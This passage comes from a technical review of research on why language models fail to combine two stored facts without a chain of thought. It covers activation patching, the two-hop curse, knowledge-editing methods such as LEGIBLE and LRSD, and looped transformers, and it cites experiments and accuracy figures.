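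Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran a cleaner test by controlling what the patch contained. In questions such as who is head of state of a person's country of citizenship, Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the country with the model's own representation of the right country, taken from a neutral sentence of the form "This is about Japan". In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, the patch worked in layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers. Across the models tested, patching at the best layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% reached when the question named the country.

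This is good evidence that the second hop can use the bridge entity only if it is available by a certain layer, a limit Shi describes as part of a *reading window*. It does not show how often the bridge entity arrives too late in ordinary failures. If Llama 3 8B has a similar limit, the average layer for the bridge entity in its failures, 11.9, would be close to or past that limit, but a comparison across different models is weak evidence.

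### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The timing argument assumes that models answer one hop after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenged this using MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. They applied Patchscopes to questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, and recorded the earliest layer in which each entity appeared. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

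| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first layer of the first bridge entity, at the question's subject | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Average first layer of the final answer, at the last position | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Questions in which the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity | 37% | 46% | 70% |

A model that worked strictly hop by hop would have the result of the first hop before the answer to a four-hop question. Liu and colleagues call the reverse order *layer-order inversion*. In the averages for GPT-J, the first bridge entity still appeared first at every question length. With four hops, however, the final answer appeared at the last position before any of the bridge entities did there.

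Two features of the method weaken the finding. First, the earliest match may be a lucky guess because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, states from early layers often produce noisy text that may name a common country or city by chance. When they filtered out the text least related to the question, the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 8B remained but shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the filter. Second, their set of correct answers required only that the model get the combined question and every single hop right, so unlike Biran and colleagues' set, it could include questions that the model answered through a shortcut.

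Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with a *recall-and-extract* account. In early layers, the MLPs bring up many facts that fit the words so far, including possible final answers. In later layers, attention picks out the one that fits the question. A model may therefore reach an answer by several paths at once:

P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise path) × P(hop 1) × … × P(hop k) + P(direct path) × P(answer by direct recall) + other paths

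This form suggests why inversion might grow with the number of hops. If each hop succeeds 80% of the time, the stepwise path succeeds 64% of the time with two hops but only 41% with four. Direct recall does not have this added chance of failure at each hop.

To see which positions mattered, they ran each question with noise added to its subject and copied hidden states from that run into the normal one. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject did, especially with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, which answered more of the questions, the subject mattered much more. Direct recall may therefore occur mainly in weaker models, but this is a guess based on only two models, both small and old by the standards of late 2026.

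The account also explains back-patching as strengthening a weak memory, rather than making a late result available in time. Putting a late state into an early layer makes the final answer easier to recall there. Similarly, a written chain of thought helps because the bridge entity's name gives the model a better cue for the answer.

### Telling the two accounts apart

| Observation | If late results cause the failures | If weak recall causes the failures |
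|---|---|---|
| Order of entities in successful answers | Bridge entity, then answer | Either order |
| Swapping in another bridge entity | The answer changes to match | The answer can stay the same if direct recall dominates |
| Failed questions | The bridge entity forms late | The answer is faint in early layers, whenever the bridge entity forms |
| Late states that repair a failure | They contain the bridge entity | They may contain only hints of the answer |

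The order of entities supports the timing account on two-hop questions without shortcuts but is evidence against it on longer questions. Replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model uses the bridge entity on at least one question, though it also used a shortcut.

The evidence on failures is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that the final answer appeared less often in early layers when a model failed, as their account predicts. But a model that missed the second hop because of timing would probably also show less of the answer. Comparing the layer where the bridge entity appears with the outcome of each question would be a better test than comparing averages.

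Shi's experiment does not distinguish between the two accounts, because both place fact recall in early or middle layers and so predict that a late patch will fail. Inserting the wrong country at an early layer would be a better test, since only a model that uses the bridge entity should change its answer to that country's head of state.

The accounts are also compatible, as the formula with both paths shows. Most likely, models often look up one fact after another on two-hop questions and rely more on direct recall as chains get longer. Lateness would then explain some failures, but the 32% to 66% from back-patching is not a reliable estimate of how many.

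### Limits on composing functions at fixed depth

Theorists have also studied how many dependent steps a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out. They treat each hop as a function, such as one that maps each person to their mother, and a multi-hop question as a composition of functions. In most of this work, the prompt lists every value of each function, so the model does not need any facts from training.

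Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit for a single attention layer. Suppose that a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n women, and asks for the profession of John's mother. With H attention heads of dimension d and numbers stored to p bits, the layer cannot answer every such question correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

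The left side is the number of bits that can pass from the list of professions to the position of the question. The layer has not yet identified John's mother, so it must send information about every woman on the list, which takes n log₂ n bits. For a layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, the limit applies to lists of about 5,300 entries or more. With 10,000 entries and randomly chosen functions, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17%.

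A second layer escapes this limit, because it can use the mother's name that the first has found. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to more layers. They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. The theorem assumes that each position can attend only to earlier ones and that the prompt lists the functions in reverse order, with the last one to apply coming first. The tokens that describe a later step therefore cannot respond to the result of an earlier one. The functions also have to be of carefully chosen, very unequal sizes. One more layer is enough to solve the task with a small model, and so is a single layer that writes out L steps of chain of thought.

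The proof by Chen and colleagues does not depend on any unproved conjecture. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that such proofs are important because conjectures about the difficulty of certain problems have been refuted. But the proof does assume limited numerical precision. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) note in *Indexing* that theorists have removed this assumption for one layer, but that the problem is still open for several layers.

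Other limits hold for any fixed number of layers but rest on conjectures:

- Peng and colleagues show that a multi-layer transformer cannot reliably decide whether a chain of permitted steps connects two points in an arbitrarily long prompt, unless two classes of problems solvable with very little memory (L and NL) are the same.
- *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that a transformer of constant depth cannot follow a chain to its end without writing out steps, if two classes of highly parallel computation (TC⁰ and NC¹) are different.

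None of these theorems predicts where a real model will fail. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that Chen and colleagues' bound would begin to apply to a 28-layer Qwen model only at prompts of around 10^(10^34) tokens. Kurtulush also found that accuracy without a chain of thought fell as problems required more sequential steps, while accuracy with one stayed roughly level. This pattern fits the general idea of a limit on serial computation, but the theorem cannot explain the drop in accuracy at prompts of a few hundred tokens.

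The closest theoretical result to the timing argument concerns facts stored in the model's weights. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models learned to answer new questions with up to four hops. In the four-hop model they examined, the bridge entities appeared in successively deeper layers. On their larger dataset, three hops required ten times as many training questions as they had used for two, and four hops required a hundred times as many.

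Yao and colleagues also proved that in the worst case the number of layers must grow with the number of hops. *AgentVidBench* (2026) restates the theorem and makes explicit its main assumption that the positions attention heads attend to do not depend on the particular question. In real models they do, so the theorem leaves open whether a real model could need fewer layers.

Even if the number of layers required grew linearly with the number of hops, a model with 32 or 80 layers would have more than enough for two hops. If such a model fails because it finds the bridge entity too late, the problem is where in the network training has placed the facts, not the total number of layers.

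## Facts a model can state but not reason with

Balesni and colleagues tested whether models miss the second hop because their facts sit in the wrong layers. They taught a model invented facts and put them in the right layers, but accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that a bridge entity can be available in time and still be unusable by the next step.

The researchers taught the facts by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. An early version of their paper called the failure the *two-hop curse*, in which a model can recall each of two facts learned by fine-tuning but cannot combine them without a chain of thought.

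### The two-hop curse

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 trios, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 trios, the training data included the single facts and the combined question, answered both with and without a chain of thought. Every question had 30 phrasings, so the training data contained 13,500 examples of direct two-hop answers. For the other 243 trios, it included only the single facts, and the combined questions served as the test. The models could not answer the test questions from memory, because the people were fictional and the two facts about a test trio never appeared in the same document.

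Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could combine them when using a chain of thought. Without one, all four performed at chance. The two open models assigned the correct answer no higher probability than the answer to another question chosen at random.

Timing alone does not explain a result this poor. If fine-tuning stored facts at random depths, the first fact would lie below the second about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%. To test the effect of order, the researchers trained first-hop facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and second-hop facts into layers 12 to 24, then trained the whole model on two-hop questions. Accuracy was barely above chance. They also rewarded the model for forming the bridge entity by layer 10, as measured by the logit lens. It learned to do this for the training trios but not the test trios.

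The models did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the models can learn to associate the person directly with the city.

Models could also combine a fictional fact with a real one. For example, researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the combined questions. That is roughly a third of what it would have scored if it always combined the facts it could recall, but it can't have memorized the answers to the combined questions.

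The proposed explanation is that the bridge entity, "Hay" in this example, takes a different form in each fact. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training rewards a hidden state that makes it write "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, "Hay" is a word in the input. To answer the two-hop question of where Russ's spouse was born, the model must use one hidden state both to identify Hay and to look up Hay's birthplace, and a state suited to producing a word may be unsuited to looking up facts about it. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay", which then becomes part of the input.

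This could also explain why storing the facts in the right order did not help. The middle layers had learned to respond to a "Hay" from the prompt, not to one that the layers below had just worked out. But this doesn't account for the success with Scala, which surprised the researchers and which they did not explain. Perhaps the original training used Scala so often as both an answer and a subject that the model links the two forms, whereas Hay occurs in only two facts.

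### Knowledge in the wrong layers

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, argue that the problem is where fine-tuning stores a fact. They took facts from biomedical and academic databases, and the models knew few of these facts beforehand. For example, they trained models to answer which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin), then tested them on which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

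They call the failure the *Knowing–Using Gap* and measure it in two ways:

accuracy gap = recall of the single facts − accuracy on the combined questions, at the end of training

time lag = epoch at which the model reliably answers a combined question − epoch at which it recalls the facts

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was taught the facts for one question at a time, it took an average of 10.9 epochs (passes through the training data) to recall them and 16.9 to combine them, a lag of 6. By the end, the model answered only a third of the combined questions correctly, an accuracy gap of 67 points. The lag excludes questions the model never learned to answer.

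Dai and colleagues used *self-patching* to find where the facts were. This method copies the hidden state at the first entity of the combined question ("embryo") from one layer into another. Doing this for every pair of layers produces a square map of source and target layers. Patching changes nothing on the diagonal, where the source and target are the same layer. Back-patching covers only the half of the map where the source is later than the target.

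Dai and colleagues repeated the scan throughout fine-tuning. Around the time a model memorized the facts, some patches already produced the right answer, though the unpatched model usually failed. In runs that later succeeded, the region of working patches spread until it reached the diagonal, while in failed runs it stopped before reaching it. They suggest that once a model can recite the facts, the training error is too small to move the knowledge further.

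When Dai and colleagues taught 1,000 facts at once to Qwen2.5-7B, the model recalled 99.6% of them but answered only 12.4% of the combined questions. Self-patching raised the second figure to 50.4%. According to the appendix, a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gives the right answer, although the table's phrase "the most effective layer" suggests a single choice for the whole test. The 50.4% therefore has the same selection problem as other searches over patches. Patching in states from unrelated questions raised accuracy to only 19.4%, but this control tried 28 options per question, against 784 in the main search, so the comparison isn't fair. Dai and colleagues call the patched result an upper bound.

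With a chain of thought, the same model answered only 39% of the combined questions, so some of the difficulty was not specific to latent reasoning. The best patches moved states into the middle layers from both late and early layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that the information is stored on either side of the layers that need it, rather than arriving too late. But a very early state may contain little more than the word "embryo", in which case the patch may help by letting the middle layers process the word afresh rather than by supplying a stored fact.

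#### Layer-wise representation self-distillation

Their remedy, *layer-wise representation self-distillation* (LRSD), does not search for a patch at test time, so it is a better test of their diagnosis. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for the difference between a middle layer and a later one at the first entity of each fact:

L = L_answer + λ × ‖h_middle − h_late‖² ÷ ‖h_late‖²

L_answer is the ordinary error in predicting the answer. The fraction is the squared distance between the middle-layer and late-layer hidden states, relative to the size of the late one, averaged over the entity's tokens. The middle layer is halfway up the network and the late layer is three-quarters of the way up. The method holds the late state fixed when it computes the correction, so only the middle state moves. The weight λ sets how much the fraction counts relative to L_answer.

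With λ = 1, accuracy on combined questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two small Llama models improved much less, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. LRSD scored higher in every comparison between runs with the same random seed, and recall of the single facts barely changed.

The researchers chose the layers in a pilot on Qwen2.5-3B, using the same facts as the main test, but they used the same layers for the other three models. In the pilot, pulling layer 18 toward the *earlier* layer 11 also raised accuracy, from 10.2% to 15.9%, which is hard to explain as moving knowledge down from late layers. Pulling layer 18 toward layer 9 destroyed most of the model's recall, so the method is also sensitive to the choice of layers.

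### Practice with the new fact

Another explanation is that the model has learned to repeat the fact but has not been trained to use it. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *knowledge editing*, where researchers replace a fact the model already knows. Their method, CaKE, adds small reasoning problems to the training data. For example, if the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan, one problem describes what colors three people are wearing, and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to find the page that mentions that person's country, using Japan as an intermediate result.

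On a set of MQuAKE questions, CaKE raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B to 57.3%, compared with 27.6% for fine-tuning on the facts alone. But this score combines two kinds of question. If the edit changes the last hop, the answer is the word that the model was fine-tuned to write. The model has to use the new fact to find a further answer only if the edit changes an earlier hop.

The two-hop curse is evidence against the simplest version of this diagnosis, because 13,500 practice examples on some trios did not help with the others. Practice questions about the new fact may also be unnecessary. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) located the parts of a model that carry out a multi-hop computation and fine-tuned only those parts on the edited fact. With GPT-2 Large they scored 50.4% on MQuAKE, against 35.0% for CaKE. The gap was smaller with the larger GPT-J, at 59.3%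 against 56.3%, and their scores mix the same two kinds of question.

### A fact in the wrong form

In the two-hop MQuAKE test for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of the 300 cases ended in the newly taught word. So Shi also separately measured *bridge accuracy*, the share of correct answers on 213 questions where an edited first fact leads to an unedited second one.

For instance, one edit changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal. When asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the fine-tuned model still answered "Rome". Another edit changed the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, the model answered "Latvia", so it could produce the new bridge entity but not retrieve a fact about it.

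#### The reading window

The experiment with inserted countries showed that the second hop needs the bridge entity by an early or middle layer. To find out how long the second hop needs it, Shi took questions that the unedited model answered correctly and blocked attention to the bridge entity's position from a chosen layer upward. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the answers stayed correct when blocking began at layer 24 of 28, and 86% when it began at layer 22. Shi therefore puts the reading window at layers 2 to 24. Across the three models tested, however, over half of the correct answers stayed correct even when blocking began in the early layers, so the models must have reached those answers by some other route.

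Shi found that after plain fine-tuning, the layer-24 hidden state at the bridge position was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before the edit. Replacing this state with the one the original model produces when it reads the new entity's name raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, whichever of the earlier methods had taught the fact. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy in any model, so the improvement depends on which entity's state is inserted.

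Shi calls this requirement a *read-write contract*, meaning that training on a fact must produce the representation that later computation reads. Plain fine-tuning does not meet this requirement because it teaches the model to say "Portugal" without teaching it to represent the phrase "the country where gelato originated" internally as Portugal.

#### LEGIBLE, term by term

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains that form directly. Its loss is

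L = L_LM + w × (L_read + L_keep)

*L_LM* is the usual language-modeling loss on the new fact and its paraphrases. It teaches the model to state the fact.

*L_read* makes the bridge phrase look like the new entity:

L_read = ‖h(description) − e(new entity)‖² ÷ ‖e(new entity)‖²

Here h(description) is the edited model's hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of origin of gelato". The target, e(new entity), is the original model's hidden state at "Portugal" in the sentence "This is about Portugal". Both come from the layer where the reading window ends, and the loss averages over several descriptions.

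*L_keep* protects other facts of the same kind. For three other subjects, such as pizza, it penalizes any change in the hidden state at the end of the corresponding description:

L_keep = average of ‖h(other description) − h_original(other description)‖² ÷ ‖h_original(other description)‖²

Without this term, editing the model's fact about gelato could make it call other foods Portuguese too. Shi fixed the weight w at 3 before the test. The training data contain no multi-hop questions.

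The table gives bridge accuracy in three models. The first row is the unedited model's accuracy on the same questions with their original facts.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LRSD | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The most convincing test of the diagnosis changed only the target in L_read. Pulling the bridge toward the vector that makes the model write the new entity gave 22–23% across the three models, and pulling it toward the entity's input embedding (the vector for its name that the first layer receives) gave 25–27%. Having the right entity at the right layer was therefore not enough for the next reasoning step to use it.

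But a single state can evidently support both saying and reading. When Shi used a state from a prompt where the model was about to copy the entity's name, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was 67%, almost as good as LEGIBLE. The problem seems to be that fine-tuning does not require a state to support both.

Surprisingly, the model can use a newly taught fact more easily than its own knowledge. The 54% may slightly understate the unedited model's ability, because that model often starts by writing out its reasoning and had only ten tokens for its answer. In a fairer comparison, Shi gave both models four examples of direct answers and used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew. The edited model still did better, with 67% accuracy on the original questions compared with 54% before the edit.

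A stricter score, which rejected answers that named the bridge entity or the old answer, lowered LEGIBLE to 50% and the model's own knowledge to 35%. LEGIBLE also made Qwen2.5-7B lose about a third of the neighboring facts it had right before an edit, though plain fine-tuning made it lose more than half.

Shi also tested LEGIBLE on the benchmark where fictional people have real favorites. Llama 3 8B answered 49% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 17% after plain fine-tuning and 67% when the question named the real entity. This is a large improvement on the easier version of the two-hop curse. Shi did not test the harder version, where both facts are invented and the original model has no useful way of processing "Hay".

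### Why LRSD helps in one study and hurts in the other

LRSD roughly doubled accuracy in two of the models that Dai and colleagues tested, but fell below plain fine-tuning in all three of Shi's. Both used the same relative layers and λ = 1, so the settings of the method do not explain the difference. The experiments differed in almost everything else:

| | Dai and colleagues | Shi |
|---|---|---|
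| First fact | New to the model | Replaces a fact the model knows |
| Second fact | Also taught by fine-tuning | Known from original training |
| Bridge | An entity in two newly taught facts | A familiar entity, such as a country |
| Facts taught together | 1,000 | 1 |
| Model size | 1 to 3 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion |
| Correct if | The whole output matches | The answer appears in the first ten tokens, in either of two phrasings |
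| Plain fine-tuning → LRSD | 9.6% → 18.7% (Qwen2.5-3B) | 30% → 23% (Qwen2.5-7B) |

The source of the second fact probably matters most. In Shi's test, the second hop relies on old knowledge, which LRSD damaged badly. A model that has lost the fact of who governs Japan can't answer the second hop, however well it represents Japan. Llama 3 8B retained only 7% of the unrelated facts it had already learned after LRSD, compared with 65% after plain fine-tuning. The two Qwen models retained 55% and 47% after LRSD, compared with 83% and 75% after plain fine-tuning. Llama also had by far the lowest bridge accuracy.

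In Dai and colleagues' test, the second fact was in the training data, so fine-tuning kept reinforcing it. They report that the model could still recall the taught facts, but they don't report what happened to the rest of its knowledge. One of their measurements suggests that the change was broad. After training with λ = 1, the middle and late states at the first entity were almost identical, even on combined questions the model had never seen, so the layers between them were changing that position very little. Training on a thousand different facts may also limit the damage better than repeating one fact for 40 epochs.

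The choice of bridge entity may also matter. When fine-tuning teaches both facts, it can jointly shape how the model produces IGFBP3 and how it looks up facts about it, so any internal representation that works for both steps is enough. When the bridge is a familiar country, its representation has to match the one the model learned to use for the second hop in its original training. Late-layer states from the subject may also carry traces of the old country, a problem that does not arise with new facts.

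These explanations fit the numbers, but neither study tested them. One way to test them would be to run LRSD on Shi's edits with a term like L_keep to protect existing knowledge. If accuracy rose above that of plain fine-tuning, the damage would be the main cause. Otherwise, the form of the bridge would be the better explanation.

### Wrong place, wrong form or too little practice

For familiar bridge entities in models of this size, the best-supported explanation is that the intermediate answer is in the wrong form. Shi changed only the form, keeping the layer and position the same, and accuracy changed a great deal.

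Where an edit stores a fact still matters, partly because the location affects the fact's form. AlphaEdit, a method that edits MLPs in early layers, has no target for the bridge entity, yet it reached a bridge accuracy of 53% in Qwen2.5-7B. Shi suggests that it works because it stores the new fact where the model keeps its own facts. But AlphaEdit depends on the question naming the subject of the edited fact. When the edit changed only the second hop, whose subject is a bridge entity the question doesn't name, accuracy was 9%.

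Lack of practice is a poor explanation for what happens during fine-tuning, since CaKE did about as well as plain fine-tuning on questions that require using the new fact. But practice may still matter when a model first learns to combine facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that small models trained from scratch could combine facts only about people who had appeared in training examples that combined facts.

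None of the diagnoses fully explains the original curse. Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis about outputs and inputs fits it, but nobody in these studies has eliminated the curse by giving an invented bridge entity a better form.

### What tests on small models leave open

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the trend with size is unclear. In Shi's tests, bridge accuracy after plain fine-tuning rose only from 30% in Qwen2.5-7B to 38% in the 14-billion version, and LEGIBLE still reached 78%. But in the *CaKE* experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 53.2% after plain fine-tuning, nearly twice the 27.6% of the 8-billion model, and CaKE's lead over plain fine-tuning shrank from about 30 points to 12. Some of the larger model's gain may come from questions that end in the taught word, so it does not show that the model is free of the curse.

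GPT-4o's failure on invented facts suggests that the curse is not limited to very small models. But Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's commercial service, which may teach new facts less well than direct training. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini even with a chain of thought. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and a result from that service provides little evidence about how developers add knowledge to frontier models in late 2026.

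Combining facts remains difficult for much larger open models, though the tests of these models used facts from their original training. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, although they could state every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts, they answered every question correctly.

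That perfect score suggests that failures in smaller models may not persist at the frontier. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and found that they barely beat guessing on a simple two-hop question, even with the facts in the prompt. The tasks differ, however, so the comparison is not exact.

The exact layers are even less likely to carry over. The reading window ends at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B but at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and a looped model could reuse its layers in ways these tests do not cover. Finding the window in a frontier model requires access to its hidden states, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Researchers could teach the largest of these the same invented facts and test whether plain fine-tuning still leaves the old entity at the bridge.

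## Layers that never learned to take an intermediate result as input

Researchers who test a pretrained model rarely know whether its training data ever combined the two facts in a question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training a small transformer from scratch on invented facts. The model recalled each fact on its own and found the bridge entity early enough to look up the second fact. But the lookup worked only if that fact had already served as a second hop in training.

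### Four kinds of two-hop question

The invented facts connect 2,000 entities through 200 relations. Each entity and relation is a single token with no other meaning, so a fact is three tokens, such as "e5 r2 e9". The two-hop question "e5 r2 r7" starts at e5 and follows r2, then r7. The model must name the final entity without writing the bridge entity, e9.

All 40,000 facts appeared in training on their own. Zhang and colleagues also built 273,600 two-hop training questions, using only 95% of the facts. Call these facts *practiced* and the remaining 5% *isolated*. That gives four kinds of test question, none of which the model had seen before. The table shows how an eight-layer model in the style of GPT-2 did on them:

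| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | About 100% |
| Isolated | Practiced | Over 80% |
| Practiced | Isolated | Almost zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost zero |

The model memorized its training questions, then learned to answer the first kind of test question and, much later, the second. It still failed on the other two kinds after 3.5 million training steps.

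This four-way split comes from *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which also found that a fact's position in the training questions matters. When the researchers stopped using certain facts as second hops in training but kept using them as first hops, the model failed on test questions that needed those facts as second hops. Its other answers were unaffected.

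### Swapping one route to an entity for another

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to locate the bridge entity in layer 5, at the token of the first relation, which suggests that the model had found it and that the failures had another cause. They then replaced the hidden state there with one from a different single fact whose answer is the same entity. With real facts, this would be like replacing the state for "the performer of Imagine" with the state for "the spouse of Yoko Ono", since both are John Lennon.

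Early in training, these swaps usually made the answer wrong. Swaps from practiced facts began to work as accuracy rose on the first kind of question, and those from isolated facts did so later, as accuracy rose on the second kind. Replacing the state with noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using that position. By the end of training, the upper layers could use a bridge entity found through an isolated fact, so the failure is probably in the second hop.

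The next reasoning step could not always use an intermediate result that was decodable. When Ye and colleagues' model still failed on questions with an isolated first fact, the logit lens could already recover the bridge entity in 81% of cases.

### Naming an entity and looking something up from it

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure by comparing what the two tasks require of the upper layers. Suppose "e9 r7 e4" is an isolated fact:

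- **Single fact, "e9 r7":** the lower layers find e4, and the upper layers only have to name it.
- **Two-hop question, "e5 r2 r7":** the lower layers find e9, and the upper layers have to combine it with r7 to find e4.

Training on the single fact therefore never requires the upper layers to look up e4 from e9.

To test this, the researchers fitted one matrix W that predicts the final hidden state from an earlier one:

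h_final ≈ W h_layer

The fit from layer 5 was nearly perfect for single facts, as we would expect if the remaining layers only translate a finished result into an output. The fit was clearly worse for two-hop questions. These results show what the upper layers do with single facts, but not whether they could do more.

In a second, more direct experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped layers 6 to 8 from attending to the position holding the lookup's input. This barely affected answers to single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. Blocking the lower layers had the opposite effect. So the model looks up single facts in its lower layers and second hops in its upper ones.

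The upper layers look up practiced facts well, but they lack the isolated facts in a form that they can look up from a hidden state. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that single-fact training teaches these layers "mapping" rather than "reasoning" is therefore a little too broad.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gave a similar explanation two years earlier. It found that a similar model stored all its facts in the lower layers, but stored second copies in the upper layers only of facts that had served as the second step of a two-step question, because training didn't reward it for copying the rest. The model fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps but needed around 50 times as many to answer new combinations of facts it had practiced combining, a delay known as *grokking*. It never learned to combine facts it had seen only in isolation.

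In the same work, by contrast, a model succeeded even with isolated facts when it had to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages. It could look up both values in parallel in the lower layers, so it did not need a second copy of the facts. This suggests that the model had learned the isolated facts well enough but had not stored them where a second hop could use them.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that the bridge entity for an isolated fact appears too late for the second hop. In their eight-layer model, the bridge entity became decodable around layer 5 for practiced facts but only at layer 7 or later for isolated ones. Timing explains Zhang and colleagues' results less well. Their model usually succeeded when only the first fact was isolated, so it must have found those bridge entities in time.

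### Teaching the upper layers the missing facts

If the upper layers lack certain facts, training them on those facts should help. Zhang and colleagues collected the layer-5 hidden states that represented each entity and relation in two-hop training questions. For every isolated fact, they fed the matching pair of states directly into layer 6 and trained the layers above to give the right answer. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities.

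Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that the model had failed, although the extra training contained no new two-hop questions. The extra training took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training. The improvement is good evidence for the diagnosis, but it does not show that the upper layers acquired a general skill, because the extra training supplied the facts that the test required.

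In a variation, the researchers trained the upper half of the model on the facts' ordinary input vectors instead of hidden states. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but fell to about 6% when only the first was. The extra training apparently disrupted the format in which the upper layers received bridge entities from isolated facts.

### How a loop returns a late result to early layers

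The other repair makes the two halves of the model share their weights, so that layers 5 to 8 are copies of layers 1 to 4. The model is then a looped transformer that runs one block of four layers twice. With f for the block and H₀ for the input vectors,

H₁ = f(H₀), H₂ = f(H₁)

The model reads its answer from H₂. If "Texas" forms only in the block's fourth layer, the second layer can still look up Austin on the next pass. The model needs only one copy of each fact, because both passes use the same memory.

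With shared weights, the model answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact was isolated, and 84% when both were. An appendix reports only about 60% with both facts isolated, and deeper looped models did better than shallow ones, so the size of the gain depends on the setup. On English sentences built from Wikidata facts, models trained from scratch reached 62% to 66% accuracy when both facts were isolated.

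Sharing weights also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues compared the entity's layer-5 state with the layer-1 state that the same entity has when it appears as a word in the input. With weight sharing, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones, rose from −0.003 to 0.81.

Kohli and colleagues showed that a four-layer block run twice learned to combine isolated facts, while an ordinary eight-layer model never did, so the benefit does not come from depth alone. Extra passes at test time also let a model trained on up to 12 hops with eight passes answer questions with up to 19 hops, though too many passes made its answers worse.

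Looping a model's layers does not guarantee that the next pass can use an intermediate result. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model on two separate sets of entities but included two-hop training questions about only one. On the other set, the model answered 8.3% of two-hop questions correctly, even though the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first pass. This test is harder than Zhang and colleagues', where the same entities appeared in both practiced and isolated facts.

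Fu and colleagues then changed the hidden state between passes, at the bridge position only:

h ← (1 − α) h + α e(top token)

Here e(top token) is the normalized input vector for the token that the logit lens ranks highest. With α = 0.1, accuracy rose to 25.9%, and with α around 0.5 it approached 100%. The model's own state determines the token, so the procedure needs no answer key. It has much the same effect as generating the bridge entity as text and feeding it back in as input, but without producing any text.

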